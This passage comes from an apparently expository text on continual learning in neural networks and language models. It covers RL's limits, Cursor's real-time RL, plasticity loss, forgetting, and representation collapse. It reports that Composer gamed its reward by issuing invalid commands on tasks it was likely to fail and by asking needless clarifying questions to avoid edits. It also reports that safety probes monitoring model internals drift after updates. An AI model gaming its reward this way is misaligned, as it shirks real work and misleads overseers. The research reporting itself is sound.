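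They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the original model, and found that the original model was already likely to write them. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers two problems with 16 answers from each model.

One explanation is that the model learns only from answers it produces. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a set of eight attempts will include a correct answer less than 1% of the time. When all eight fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems can make the correct answer even rarer.

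Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A distilled model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts tested. This suggests that the original model was large enough to learn new solutions but had difficulty finding them on its own.

The published scores for Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't show whether the models learned to solve new problems or only became more reliable. Zhao and colleagues scored one attempt per problem in Absolute Zero, and Huang and colleagues used either one attempt or the average of 32 in R-Zero. Andrew Zhao, who led Absolute Zero, also co-authored Yue's paper. The two papers are compatible, because a model can become much more reliable by training on its own tasks without being able to solve anything new.

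The opposing view is that reinforcement learning can go beyond the original model if it runs for long enough on suitable problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes this view in its title. A curriculum is a planned order of training problems. The order could matter when, for example, a problem requires five independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The model will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so practising on it is almost useless. If the model first practises the steps in easier problems and reaches 90% on each, it will solve the whole problem 59% of the time.

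Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model could already take every step, and could in principle have produced the full solution. But its chance of doing so in 256 attempts was about 0.3%, so the problem would count as newly solvable under pass@256. It seems reasonable to call this a new ability, since nobody could in practice have used the old model to solve the problem. If so, making old steps more reliable can create new abilities.

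The same calculation suggests that longer training would need new problems as the model improves. Yue and colleagues saw the range of solvable problems shrink as training continued on a fixed set. They left open whether much larger training runs could surpass the original model. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the original still did better. R-Zero supplies harder problems each round, but its score still fell in the fourth.

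MuZero shows that reinforcement learning can build features for superhuman play from random starting weights, so the method itself does not limit a system to what it could already do. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models may lack good ways to explore the huge space of possible text, or may need longer interactions with an environment. Their results support their conclusion well for the training runs they tested, on models with up to 32 billion weights, but are weaker evidence about systems that train for much longer on changing problems.

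### What the scores can't show about features

Yue and colleagues compared the models' outputs, which are weak evidence of changes to their features. A model could solve the same problems more reliably by relying more on features it already has, as the robot did when it raised the weight of "charger in view". It could also build a new feature that detects calculation errors, which might make it more reliable without enabling it to solve any problems it could never solve before.

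The size of the updates gives a rough clue to how much training changes the model's features. Zhao and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.000001. AdamW divides each update by the usual size of the gradient, so a weight typically moves by no more than about a millionth per update. 200 updates in the same direction would move it by about 0.0002. Weights in large language models are often around a few hundredths in size, so this is a change of about 1%. Such small changes look more like adjusting existing features than replacing them, but thousands of them can add up at a single unit, so the estimate doesn't rule out new features.

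SEAL's inner loop restricts the changes in another way, by using low-rank adapters. These leave a layer's original weights fixed and learn a correction made from two much smaller sets of numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, while the layer itself has almost 17 million weights. Evidently a model can learn many of a passage's facts even when training can't freely adjust all its weights. But the correction is still part of the network, so it can change what existing features respond to.

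A direct test would freeze the layers that compute the features, train only the layers after them, and measure how much of the improvement remained. If most of it remained, the original features would have been enough to produce it. Researchers could also look for features in the trained model that have no counterpart in the original, then remove them and check whether the newly reliable answers disappear.

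The randomness of a model's output is a poor substitute for a test of its internal features. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied, but this isn't clear support for Sutton's view that learning uses up a network's initial variety. Yue and colleagues made a trained model choose its words more randomly, until its output was as unpredictable as the original model's. It solved slightly more problems over many attempts but still fewer than the original, so the added randomness evidently didn't restore all the lost solutions. The experiment doesn't show whether the features behind those solutions had disappeared.

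### Updating a deployed model from its users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses people's reactions to its models as the learning signal. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company does this for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
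2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Adjust all the model's weights.
4. Run a set of tests and release the new version if it shows no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours. Cursor reports that for Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the learning rule relies on the answers coming from the model it is updating. Old answers reflect the tendencies of an earlier version, and training on them increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

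Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Code edits by the updated model were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error or the number of cycles behind them, so readers can't tell whether later cycles improved the model as much as earlier ones.

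User feedback also accounts for only a small part of such a model's capability. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 began as Kimi 2.5, a model with publicly available weights. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

Composer still found ways to exploit the reward, even though real users are harder to satisfy than a fixed test. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example has no effect. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so an invalid command is the better choice. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures.

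Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell steeply until engineers noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that each such trick works like a bug report, which is fair as long as someone is watching for the tricks. Part of the improvement therefore comes from people repairing the verifier.

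In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed accepted Tab and Composer as examples of continual learning but called the method inefficient. He wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. If 99 users want spaces at the start of a line, one wants tabs, and each has equal influence, the average update still pushes toward spaces at 98% of the strength it would have if all 100 wanted spaces.

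Pooled training can partly avoid this conflict by teaching a rule that depends on context, such as following the style of the surrounding code. The user who prefers tabs then gets them without any change to the weights. This works for choices that many users' data can teach, which may include much of what people want from an assistant. It works less well for a private method that appears in only one company's projects, if the model has no features suited to representing it. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would reduce the conflict but still pool data within each organization.

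Javed also explained that companies pool data because updating all of a model's weights from a single example damages what it learned before, whereas a large batch averages out much of the harm. Cursor likewise reports that its learning signal is noisy and requires large batches. One person rarely produces enough data for a batch that size.

SEAL comes closer to what Javed wants, because it can teach one copy of a model the contents of a single passage. But when Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits to the same model one after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

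## Losing the ability to learn, and losing what was learned

SEAL's falling accuracy on earlier passages is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which later learning destroys the results of earlier learning. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner moves to a new house every month. It has forgotten if it learns the tenth house well but can no longer find the charger in the first. A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. The vacuum cleaner might have learned the first house in a day but need a week for the hundredth, and still dock less reliably there.

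An agent that has forgotten something can relearn it if it is still plastic. For an agent meant to keep improving its own features, loss of plasticity is therefore a more basic threat than forgetting.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues, who developed continual backpropagation, tested for loss of plasticity with a long series of tasks. In each, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images. The researchers measured its accuracy on 200 new images, then moved on to another pair. Because the tasks were equally hard, a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

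In the earlier version of the work, Dohare and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden features, so by then the network's learned features were adding almost nothing. The largest of the three step sizes they plotted gave the best results on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. With smaller steps, accuracy rose for a while before it fell.

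Continual backpropagation kept accuracy high over 5,000 tasks and did best overall. Two older methods also performed well. L2 regularization pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update, and Shrink and Perturb does the same while adding small random changes.

In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain any decline. Dohare and colleagues compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but it began to hurt after about 40 classes, and at 100 classes it left accuracy 5% lower. The network already used L2 regularization, and adding continual backpropagation removed this gap.

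The most severe failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a widely used algorithm, while the friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change and got worse with each one after that. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Even then, the data it learned from kept changing because its own behaviour kept changing. With continual backpropagation and a little L2 regularization, the robot kept improving for all 50 million steps.

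Sudden switches between unrelated tasks may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that across four benchmarks, networks stayed plastic for longer when tasks changed gradually. But in one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, the error rose with all six types of unit they tried, even though only one input bit changed at a time. The network in that test had only five hidden units, so it had little spare capacity.

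### What goes wrong inside the network

Some units stop responding. A common type, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Its slope is also zero, so no error can reach its incoming weights. Researchers call such a unit dead. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units died.

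Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, traced how a change of task can damage a network's units. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images, then reshuffled the labels. The network first had to become less confident in all its old answers, which pushed the input of many units in the same direction for every image. Some units ended up always off. Others, called "zombie" units, ended up always on, so their ReLU passed the weighted sum of their inputs through unchanged. Zombie units still receive gradients, but a weighted sum alone can't detect a combination such as exactly one of two inputs being active.

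Growing weights may also make a network less able to learn. Dohare and colleagues found that the average weight grew as performance fell, and large weights often slow gradient descent. They also found that features became redundant, which they measured with effective rank. This estimates how many distinct patterns a layer's units produce, so two identical copies of "charger in view" would count as one.

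Large learning targets can also make a network worse at learning later. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the value of its situation is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, which comes to 100. A difference of 1 between a good situation and a bad one is then only about 1% of the total. To test whether the size of the targets matters on its own, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets with a constant added to all of them. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though nothing had changed during the original training. The networks seemed to devote one dominant direction in their features to the constant, which overwhelmed the other directions.

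Several interventions help separate these causes. On the shuffled digits, L2 regularization stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity. But units kept dying and some of the loss remained, so growing weights can be only part of the cause. Shrink and Perturb also reduced the number of dead units, and it removed almost all of the plasticity loss. The network's effective rank was still lower than with ordinary training, so a network with more redundant features can be better at learning. With dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, all three measures were about the same as with ordinary training but plasticity loss was worse, so there must be at least one other cause.

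To handle large targets, Lyle and colleagues replaced the single predicted number with probabilities over a grid of values. A target of 7.3, for example, becomes a 70% probability for 7 and a 30% probability for 8. In a simple reinforcement-learning task with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, this appeared to completely remove the loss of the ability to learn, while normalizing the layers had not.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain mathematically how a network can get stuck in regions of weight values that gradient descent cannot leave. Dead units produce one kind of region and duplicated units another. If two copies of a "charger in view" unit have the same incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every update, so they stay identical however long training lasts. The researchers also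 argue that compressing features into fewer dimensions, which helps a network generalize when its data are fixed, moves it toward these regions. If they are right, learning one task well causes some loss of plasticity.

No one can yet reliably measure a network's ability to keep learning. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) reviews the proposed measures, including effective rank and the number of dead units, and notes that they cannot fully explain that ability.

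### Comparing the remedies

The bluntest remedy is to reset part of the network from time to time, which can free an agent from bad early habits. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Nikishin and colleagues found that 100 early steps of excessive training harmed one agent for hundreds of thousands of steps. But a reset also discards useful features. This loss is tolerable if the agent can retrain on stored experience, but much less so if the agent is designed to learn without storing data. Continual backpropagation avoids most of the damage by resetting one little-used unit at a time.

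Layer normalization is meant to prevent the problem instead. For each input, it adjusts the totals going into a layer's units so that they average zero and have a standard size, which makes it harder for a unit to get stuck on or off. Combined with L2 regularization, it dealt with plasticity loss in all the classification problems Lyle and colleagues considered, and none of their other methods consistently beat the combination. In Atari agents, L2 regularization interfered with learning, so the researchers used layer normalization alone, which brought modest improvements.

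Dohare and colleagues, however, found that normalization worsened the loss of learning ability on the shuffled digits. They used a different kind of normalization and did not pair it with L2. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. When a layer's output is normalized, doubling all its weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. The halved step then acts on weights twice as large, so the proportional change falls to a quarter. Growing weights therefore have the same effect as a falling learning rate, and over a long enough run the network nearly stops learning. The paper's method, Normalize-and-Project, combines normalization with keeping the size of the weights fixed. It made learning more robust in artificial tests and on Atari games, whether the games were learned one at a time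 or in sequence.

Elsayed and Mahmood's utility scores can protect old learning while restoring plasticity. Their method adds random noise to each weight's gradient and multiplies the resulting update by 1 minus the weight's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A weight with a scaled utility of 0.9 changes a tenth as much as one with a utility of 0, so the method relies on the scores being right. In their tests on streams of data that changed hundreds of times, the method kept improving while many others declined.

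With deep Fourier features, each unit outputs both the sine and the cosine of its input. When one of these curves is flat, the other is at its steepest, so the error signal can always pass through at least one of them and the pair can't die. This doesn't directly address growing weights or large targets, and the evidence for it comes mainly from image classification. Among the remedies that need little extra computation, layer normalization with limits on weight growth has the broadest support. Continual backpropagation has the strongest results over thousands of tasks, but in the walking experiments the researchers reported it only in combination with L2 regularization, because the method alone was very sensitive to its settings.

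### Whether large language models lose plasticity

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by modern standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then as many of Chinese, French and five other languages, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which it had never seen, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

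Practice on other languages made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese at first. Eventually every model started to get worse. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. From these turning points, the researchers estimated when the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by about 77%, so a larger model lasts longer, but not in proportion to its size. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly matches earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. They found no consistent sign of the problem in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion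 tokens, and the formula predicts none before about 9 trillion.

Three smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages were not necessary for the loss. The model with 27 million weights fell below its initial level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages switched.

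This study comes close to a proper test of Sutton's argument about gradient descent, since it follows one network through a long series of tasks. The results partly support him. Ordinary training does eventually reduce a network's ability to learn, but this happens considerably later in larger networks, and the effect is much weaker than in the image experiments. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with its own performance after the first cycle, not with a new network, so a model whose learning has started to slow may still learn Vietnamese faster than one starting from random weights. They also kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it during training.

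The familiar causes, weight growth and inactive units, explained even less here. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse. The model with 12 million weights lost the most ability to learn, yet its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The researchers suggest limiting weight growth more strongly and resetting inactive units, but how well these methods would work in large language models is still unknown.

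### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Losing what was learned is easier to see in language models, because they start with many abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied from outside. In reinforcement learning, it learns from scores on its own answers. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. With reinforcement learning, the model's old abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing much of its old ability.

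Their explanation depends on how far training moves the model's answers. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 30%, and wrong answers 10%. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever right answers the model gives, so it might end at 66%, 33% and 1%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer might end at 1%, 98% and 1%. Both versions are now right 99% of the time. The standard measure of the shift is the KL divergence, which adds up

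old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

over the possible answers. It is 0.14 for the first version and 2.33 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this number, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on old ones. In a small image-recognition experiment, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for changes in the weights and at most 55% for changes in the features' activity. In language models, it accounted for 71%. For the image task, they also worked out which correct labels would change the network's answers least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers used for training rather than the algorithm.

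A comparison of four training methods also found that models forgot little when trained on their own answers, whether or not the method penalized wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion, and suggests that answers sampled at the start of each pass through the data may be recent enough to help reduce forgetting.

The benefit probably has a drawback. Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning is poor at finding new solutions because the model learns only from answers it already produces. The same restriction would keep the model close to what it knew before. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found such a trade-off inside a model of the same size. The model learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but this disrupted more of its circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation.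 The paper also found that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

SEAL is only an apparent counterexample, even though its model writes its own notes and still forgets. The model writes the notes with the passage in view, then learns to produce them without it. It would have been unlikely to write them without the passage, so the training is closer to supervised fine-tuning than it first appears.

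The difference between the two methods may also be smaller than these results suggest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less when developers choose settings that also preserve old abilities. With such settings, fine-tuning was highly competitive with a method that trains on the model's own outputs. Both methods forgot severely when tuned only for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain their whole result, but it could partly explain unusually large gaps in other comparisons.

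A network may still hold some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of a behaviour from slow drift in the features behind it. One of its tests uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's features. The researchers train the probe on examples of rules kept in fine-tuning, then test it on rules that were left out. It can succeed only if the features for the missing rules are intact and still work like those for the kept rules. In that case, a little retraining might restore the lost behaviour, whereas a network whose features had drifted would have to rebuild them.

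### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

In the Sequoia Capital interview of August 2026, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure combines generate-and-test with learned step sizes like IDBD's. Most weights would get tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change, and generate-and-test would add new units to represent what the old ones can't.

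Smaller steps have some theoretical support. *PaLoRA* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, halving a step quarters the expected forgetting from that step but only halves progress on the new task. Two half-sized steps would then make the same progress with half the forgetting. But this benefit disappears if both steps push the weights in the same direction, because the weights end up where one full step would have put them.

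Small steps can't resolve a real conflict either. Suppose a blue light marks a working charger in one house and a broken one in the next. If the weight from "blue light" has a tiny step size, the robot won't learn what the light means in the second house, but if the step size is large, it will forget what the light meant in the first. The robot needs a new feature that tells the houses apart, which is why Sutton's cure needs both parts.

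But generate-and-test can itself cause forgetting. The utility of a feature that is active only in the first house will fade while the robot is in the second, as the staircase detector's does. Continual backpropagation may then replace the feature before the robot returns. Measuring utility over a longer period would protect the feature, but it would also keep more features that are useless.

Step sizes have a similar limitation. IDBD adjusts them using errors on current data, which contain no evidence that the robot is forgetting a house it no longer visits. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, addresses this by storing old data. It learns a separate step size for each weight by checking how updates affect batches that include earlier examples. Oak Lab wants to avoid storing and replaying data, so its step sizes would have to learn to protect old knowledge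 using only the past situations that happen to recur.

The results for continual backpropagation concern plasticity, so they don't show whether it prevents forgetting. In the image test with 100 classes, Dohare and colleagues deliberately kept training on the old classes to exclude forgetting from the test. Researchers also haven't yet worked out how to extend learned step sizes to deep networks. Javed added that developers couldn't just apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else.

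There is a reasonable case that forgetting can be largely cured. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) treats it as a fault of neural networks rather than as part of the problem of learning continually, and faults can be fixed. The claim that forgetting can be cured completely is much harder to defend, because a network of fixed size can't keep everything it learns and will always need some way of selecting what to lose.

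### When other parts depend on a changed feature

Replacing a unit can also break parts of the agent that rely on it, even though those parts have not changed. In the docking example, continual backpropagation replaced "floor clear ahead" with a unit that happened to respond to the charger's indicator light. Suppose the robot had an option for reaching clear floor that stopped when the old feature came on. The robot will still drive to a clear patch, but the new unit stays off there, so the option keeps running. The option's model still wrongly predicts that it will stop after a few steps, and the planner keeps choosing it.

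Continual backpropagation doesn't guard against this. Its utility score counts a unit's outgoing weights to the next layer, so a unit can score close to zero even when an option's stopping condition depends on it. Sutton and colleagues want to send credit back from planning, which would help, but only once the option had proved useful. An agent could also never replace a unit that an option uses, but that would leave fewer units free to change. Or it could discard the option and its model along with the unit, but it would then lose a skill.

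Gradual changes do less harm if the features change slowly enough for the rest of the system to adjust. Suppose the right value for some weight moves by 0.01 per update as its feature drifts, and each update closes 10% of the gap between the weight and that value. The gap will settle at about 0.1, or half that if the feature drifts half as fast. The drawback, as with OaK's separate step sizes, is that slow features take longer to improve.

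Many agents apply the same idea with target networks, which are older copies of the weights used to compute the targets for the TD error. If an agent refreshes its copy every 1,000 updates, the targets don't shift with every small change to the features. But a replaced unit still disappears from the copy at the next refresh, and the copy doesn't help an option that takes the unit as a direct input. The agent could keep an old copy of the feature for that option until it had learned a new one, but this would take extra memory for each option still using an old copy.

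The same difficulty affects probes that monitor a model's internal state, for example to detect harmful requests, because a probe depends on the features much as an option's stopping rule does. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model made the probes monitoring it less accurate. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but had moved. The damage depended on the update, and training aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information.

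The drift can be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model during training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the features back into alignment restored about half of the probes' lost performance, and the rest required a more complicated correction.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that probes fitted to an original model can still work after distillation. These findings may be compatible. A probe measures activity along one direction. If the features rotate by 60 degrees, half of the signal along that direction remains, and at 90 degrees none does. Half may be enough to tell very different kinds of prompt apart but too little for a fine distinction.

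Reinforcement learning may disrupt probes even though some researchers have found that it changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to the low-precision number format used in training, which rounded small changes away. With more precise numbers, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same. They also found that how far features drifted during training was a poor guide to forgetting. A model can therefore keep its old abilities while its features move enough to mislead a probe, and tests of those abilities would not reveal the problem. The probe still produces a reading for every input, so its users need freshly labelled examples to find out whether it still works.

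## Representations that collapse or confirm their own errors

Forgetting and lost plasticity damage a network but leave its learning signal sound. A robot that has forgotten the first house still gets a large error when it misses the charger there. But many agents compute their learning signal partly from their own features, value estimates or outputs, so the signal can also go wrong. Such an agent may reduce its error by making its features useless, or its target may move away faster than it learns.

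### Features that predict themselves

An agent can get a learning signal at every step by predicting the features it will compute from the next camera image, instead of the image itself. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and computed features.

But the agent can also reduce this error by changing what it has to predict. If it halves every feature, the squared error falls to a quarter, although it has learned nothing about the world. In representation collapse, every feature becomes constant, so the error is zero and the robot can no longer tell a charger from a staircase. Unlike dead units, collapsing features still receive errors, but the resulting updates make them less useful.

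Agents trained this way had nevertheless performed well, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why. They identified two conditions that together prevent collapse:

- The predictor learns faster than the features, so that at every step it is the best possible predictor for the current features.
- The error changes the features of the present situation but not those of the next one, which training treats as a fixed target. This is known as a stop-gradient.

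Suppose the robot shuttles between its charger and a dustbin, and its only feature is 2 at the charger and 1 at the bin. The predictor multiplies the current feature by a fixed number to predict the next one. The best multiplier is 0.8. At the charger it predicts 1.6, but the next feature is 1, so the error is 0.6. At the bin it predicts 0.8, but the next feature is 2, so the error is −1.2. Multiplying each error by the feature it came from and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 1.2 = 0. The sum must be zero, because otherwise another multiplier would predict better.

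Training now subtracts the product of the step size, the multiplier and the error from each feature value. With a step size of 0.1, the 2 falls to 1.952 and the 1 rises to 1.096. The sum of their squares, which measures the size of the feature, barely changes, from 5 to 5.01. If the error could also change the target, the values would become 1.832 and 1.156, and the sum would fall to 4.69 and keep falling as long as any error remained.

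Tang and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps, the sizes of the features and the angles between them never change, so two features that start out different can't become the same.

The theorem only prevents all the features from becoming constant together. One feature can still become constant, as in the example, where both of its values approach 1.58. A second feature that starts at right angles to the first must stay that way, so if the first becomes constant, the second has to differ between situations.

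Tang and colleagues checked both conditions in 100 randomly generated environments, using two features that started at right angles. The features began to line up when the error could change the target or when the researchers added noise to the best predictor. With the finite step sizes of ordinary training, the features partly collapsed even when both conditions were in place, although they still captured information about the environment. Real agents can't compute the best predictor at every step. They approximate it by making the predictor much smaller than the network that computes the features, so that it learns faster.

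Features that avoid collapse can still be poor. Tang and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, training never makes the features a worse summary of how situations follow one another. The features must start at right angles to each other and with equal size, the agent must sample all situations equally often, and every move must be as likely as its reverse. Even then, training can settle on features other than the most informative ones. A battery breaks the last assumption because it runs down during cleaning but doesn't recharge on the way back. In one three-situation example with one-way moves, self-prediction made almost no progress. To fix this, the researchers learned two sets of features, one predicting forward in time and the other backward, and this method improved steadily in the same example.

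*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theory to predictors that take the agent's action into account. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common variant in which the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the features. If the copy moves 1% of the way toward the current features at each step, the agent can't shrink the target as quickly as it can change its predictions. The proofs for this method cover linear features and a fixed policy. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds that a stop-gradient also keeps classes of examples apart in a simple model of classification.

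*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) gives a more general account of collapse in joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of their input. It divides the features into independent patterns. A pattern survives if the ratio of the force that makes it grow to the force that makes it shrink is above 1. In a linear model, seven known ways of preventing collapse all work by raising this ratio. The number of patterns with a ratio above 1 also limits how many distinctions the features can carry. Counting these patterns could be more useful than a yes-or-no test for collapse, but it is not yet clear how well the ratio predicts the behaviour of large nonlinear networks.

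An agent can also avoid collapse by predicting something other than its own features. MuZero predicts reward, value and policy, so constant features would leave it with large errors. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) compares two other approaches. Contrastive methods push the features of different examples apart, and reconstruction methods require the features to reproduce the input. Reconstruction prevents collapse, but it can also fill the features with irrelevant detail, as the UNREAL experiments suggested.

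### Value estimates that grow without limit

TD learning also treats its estimate for the next situation as a fixed target. Rewards anchor the estimates, so making them constant isn't enough to reduce their errors, but the estimates can still grow without limit.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives an example with two situations and one weight, w. The only feature is 1 in the first situation and 2 in the second, so the estimated values are w and 2w. The first situation leads to the second, and the reward is always zero, so the correct weight is 0.

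Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.99 and the step size is 0.1. An update in the first situation has an error of

0 + 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w

so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.98w and becomes 1.098w. Raising the first estimate by 0.098 has raised its target by almost twice as much, and the next error is larger than the last. After 50 updates the weight is about 107. The agent now values the second situation at 214, although it has never received any reward.

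A smaller step size only slows the growth, because the weight still rises at every update. Computing the targets from an older copy of the weights doesn't stop the growth either. If the agent refreshes the copy every 1,000 updates, the weight has time to reach its target of 1.98 times the copied weight, so the weight nearly doubles with each refresh. After ten refreshes, it is more than 900 times its starting value.

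Sharing features between situations is part of the cause. If each situation had its own feature, raising the first estimate would not change the second, and the first would settle at 0.99 times the second. Shared features let an agent apply what it learns in one situation to another, but they can also cause an update toward a target to move the target itself.

Whether the weight grows also depends on updates in the second situation. In a similar example in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second situation leads only back to itself. If the two situations have values of w and 2w, an update in the second has an error of 0.99 × 2w − 2w = −0.02w, so it multiplies the weight by 0.996. The weight will shrink overall only if the agent makes more than 23 of these updates for each one in the first situation. An agent learning from its own behaviour would do this, since it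 passes through the first situation once and then stays in the second. But if an agent draws both situations equally often from stored experience, the weight will grow by about 9% with every pair of updates.

Researchers call the combination behind this problem the deadly triad:

- function approximation, in which situations share features instead of having separate entries in a table
- bootstrapping, in which the agent learns estimates from other estimates
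- off-policy learning, in which the data come from different behaviour from the one the agent is evaluating.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are safe together. It attributes TD-Gammon's success to the absence of off-policy learning, since the program learned from the same self-play games whose value it was estimating. In 1995, Leemon Baird constructed a six-state example that combined all three, and the agent's weights grew without bound even though it sampled every state equally often.

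The triad can cause divergence but doesn't always. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, combines all three elements and still learned to play many games well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that DQN still carries the risk. Good features don't guarantee stability either. The lecture note mentions neural-network experiments in which the problem persisted after some pretraining of the representation.

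The OaK architecture can't easily avoid the triad. Its agent would learn about each option mostly from experience of following other options, it bootstraps, and its options share features. A newly built feature that is twice as strong in one situation as in the one before it, as in the example, could make stable estimates unstable.

Baird's remedy was to let the error change the target as well. In the two-situation example, half the squared error is ½(0.98w)², and each update along its gradient multiplies the weight by about 0.904, shrinking it toward the correct value. This is the opposite of the remedy for self-predicted features, which collapse when the error can change the target. Values differ because their error includes a reward. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on docking, setting every value to zero leaves an error of 1, whereas setting every self-predicted feature to zero leaves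 no error.

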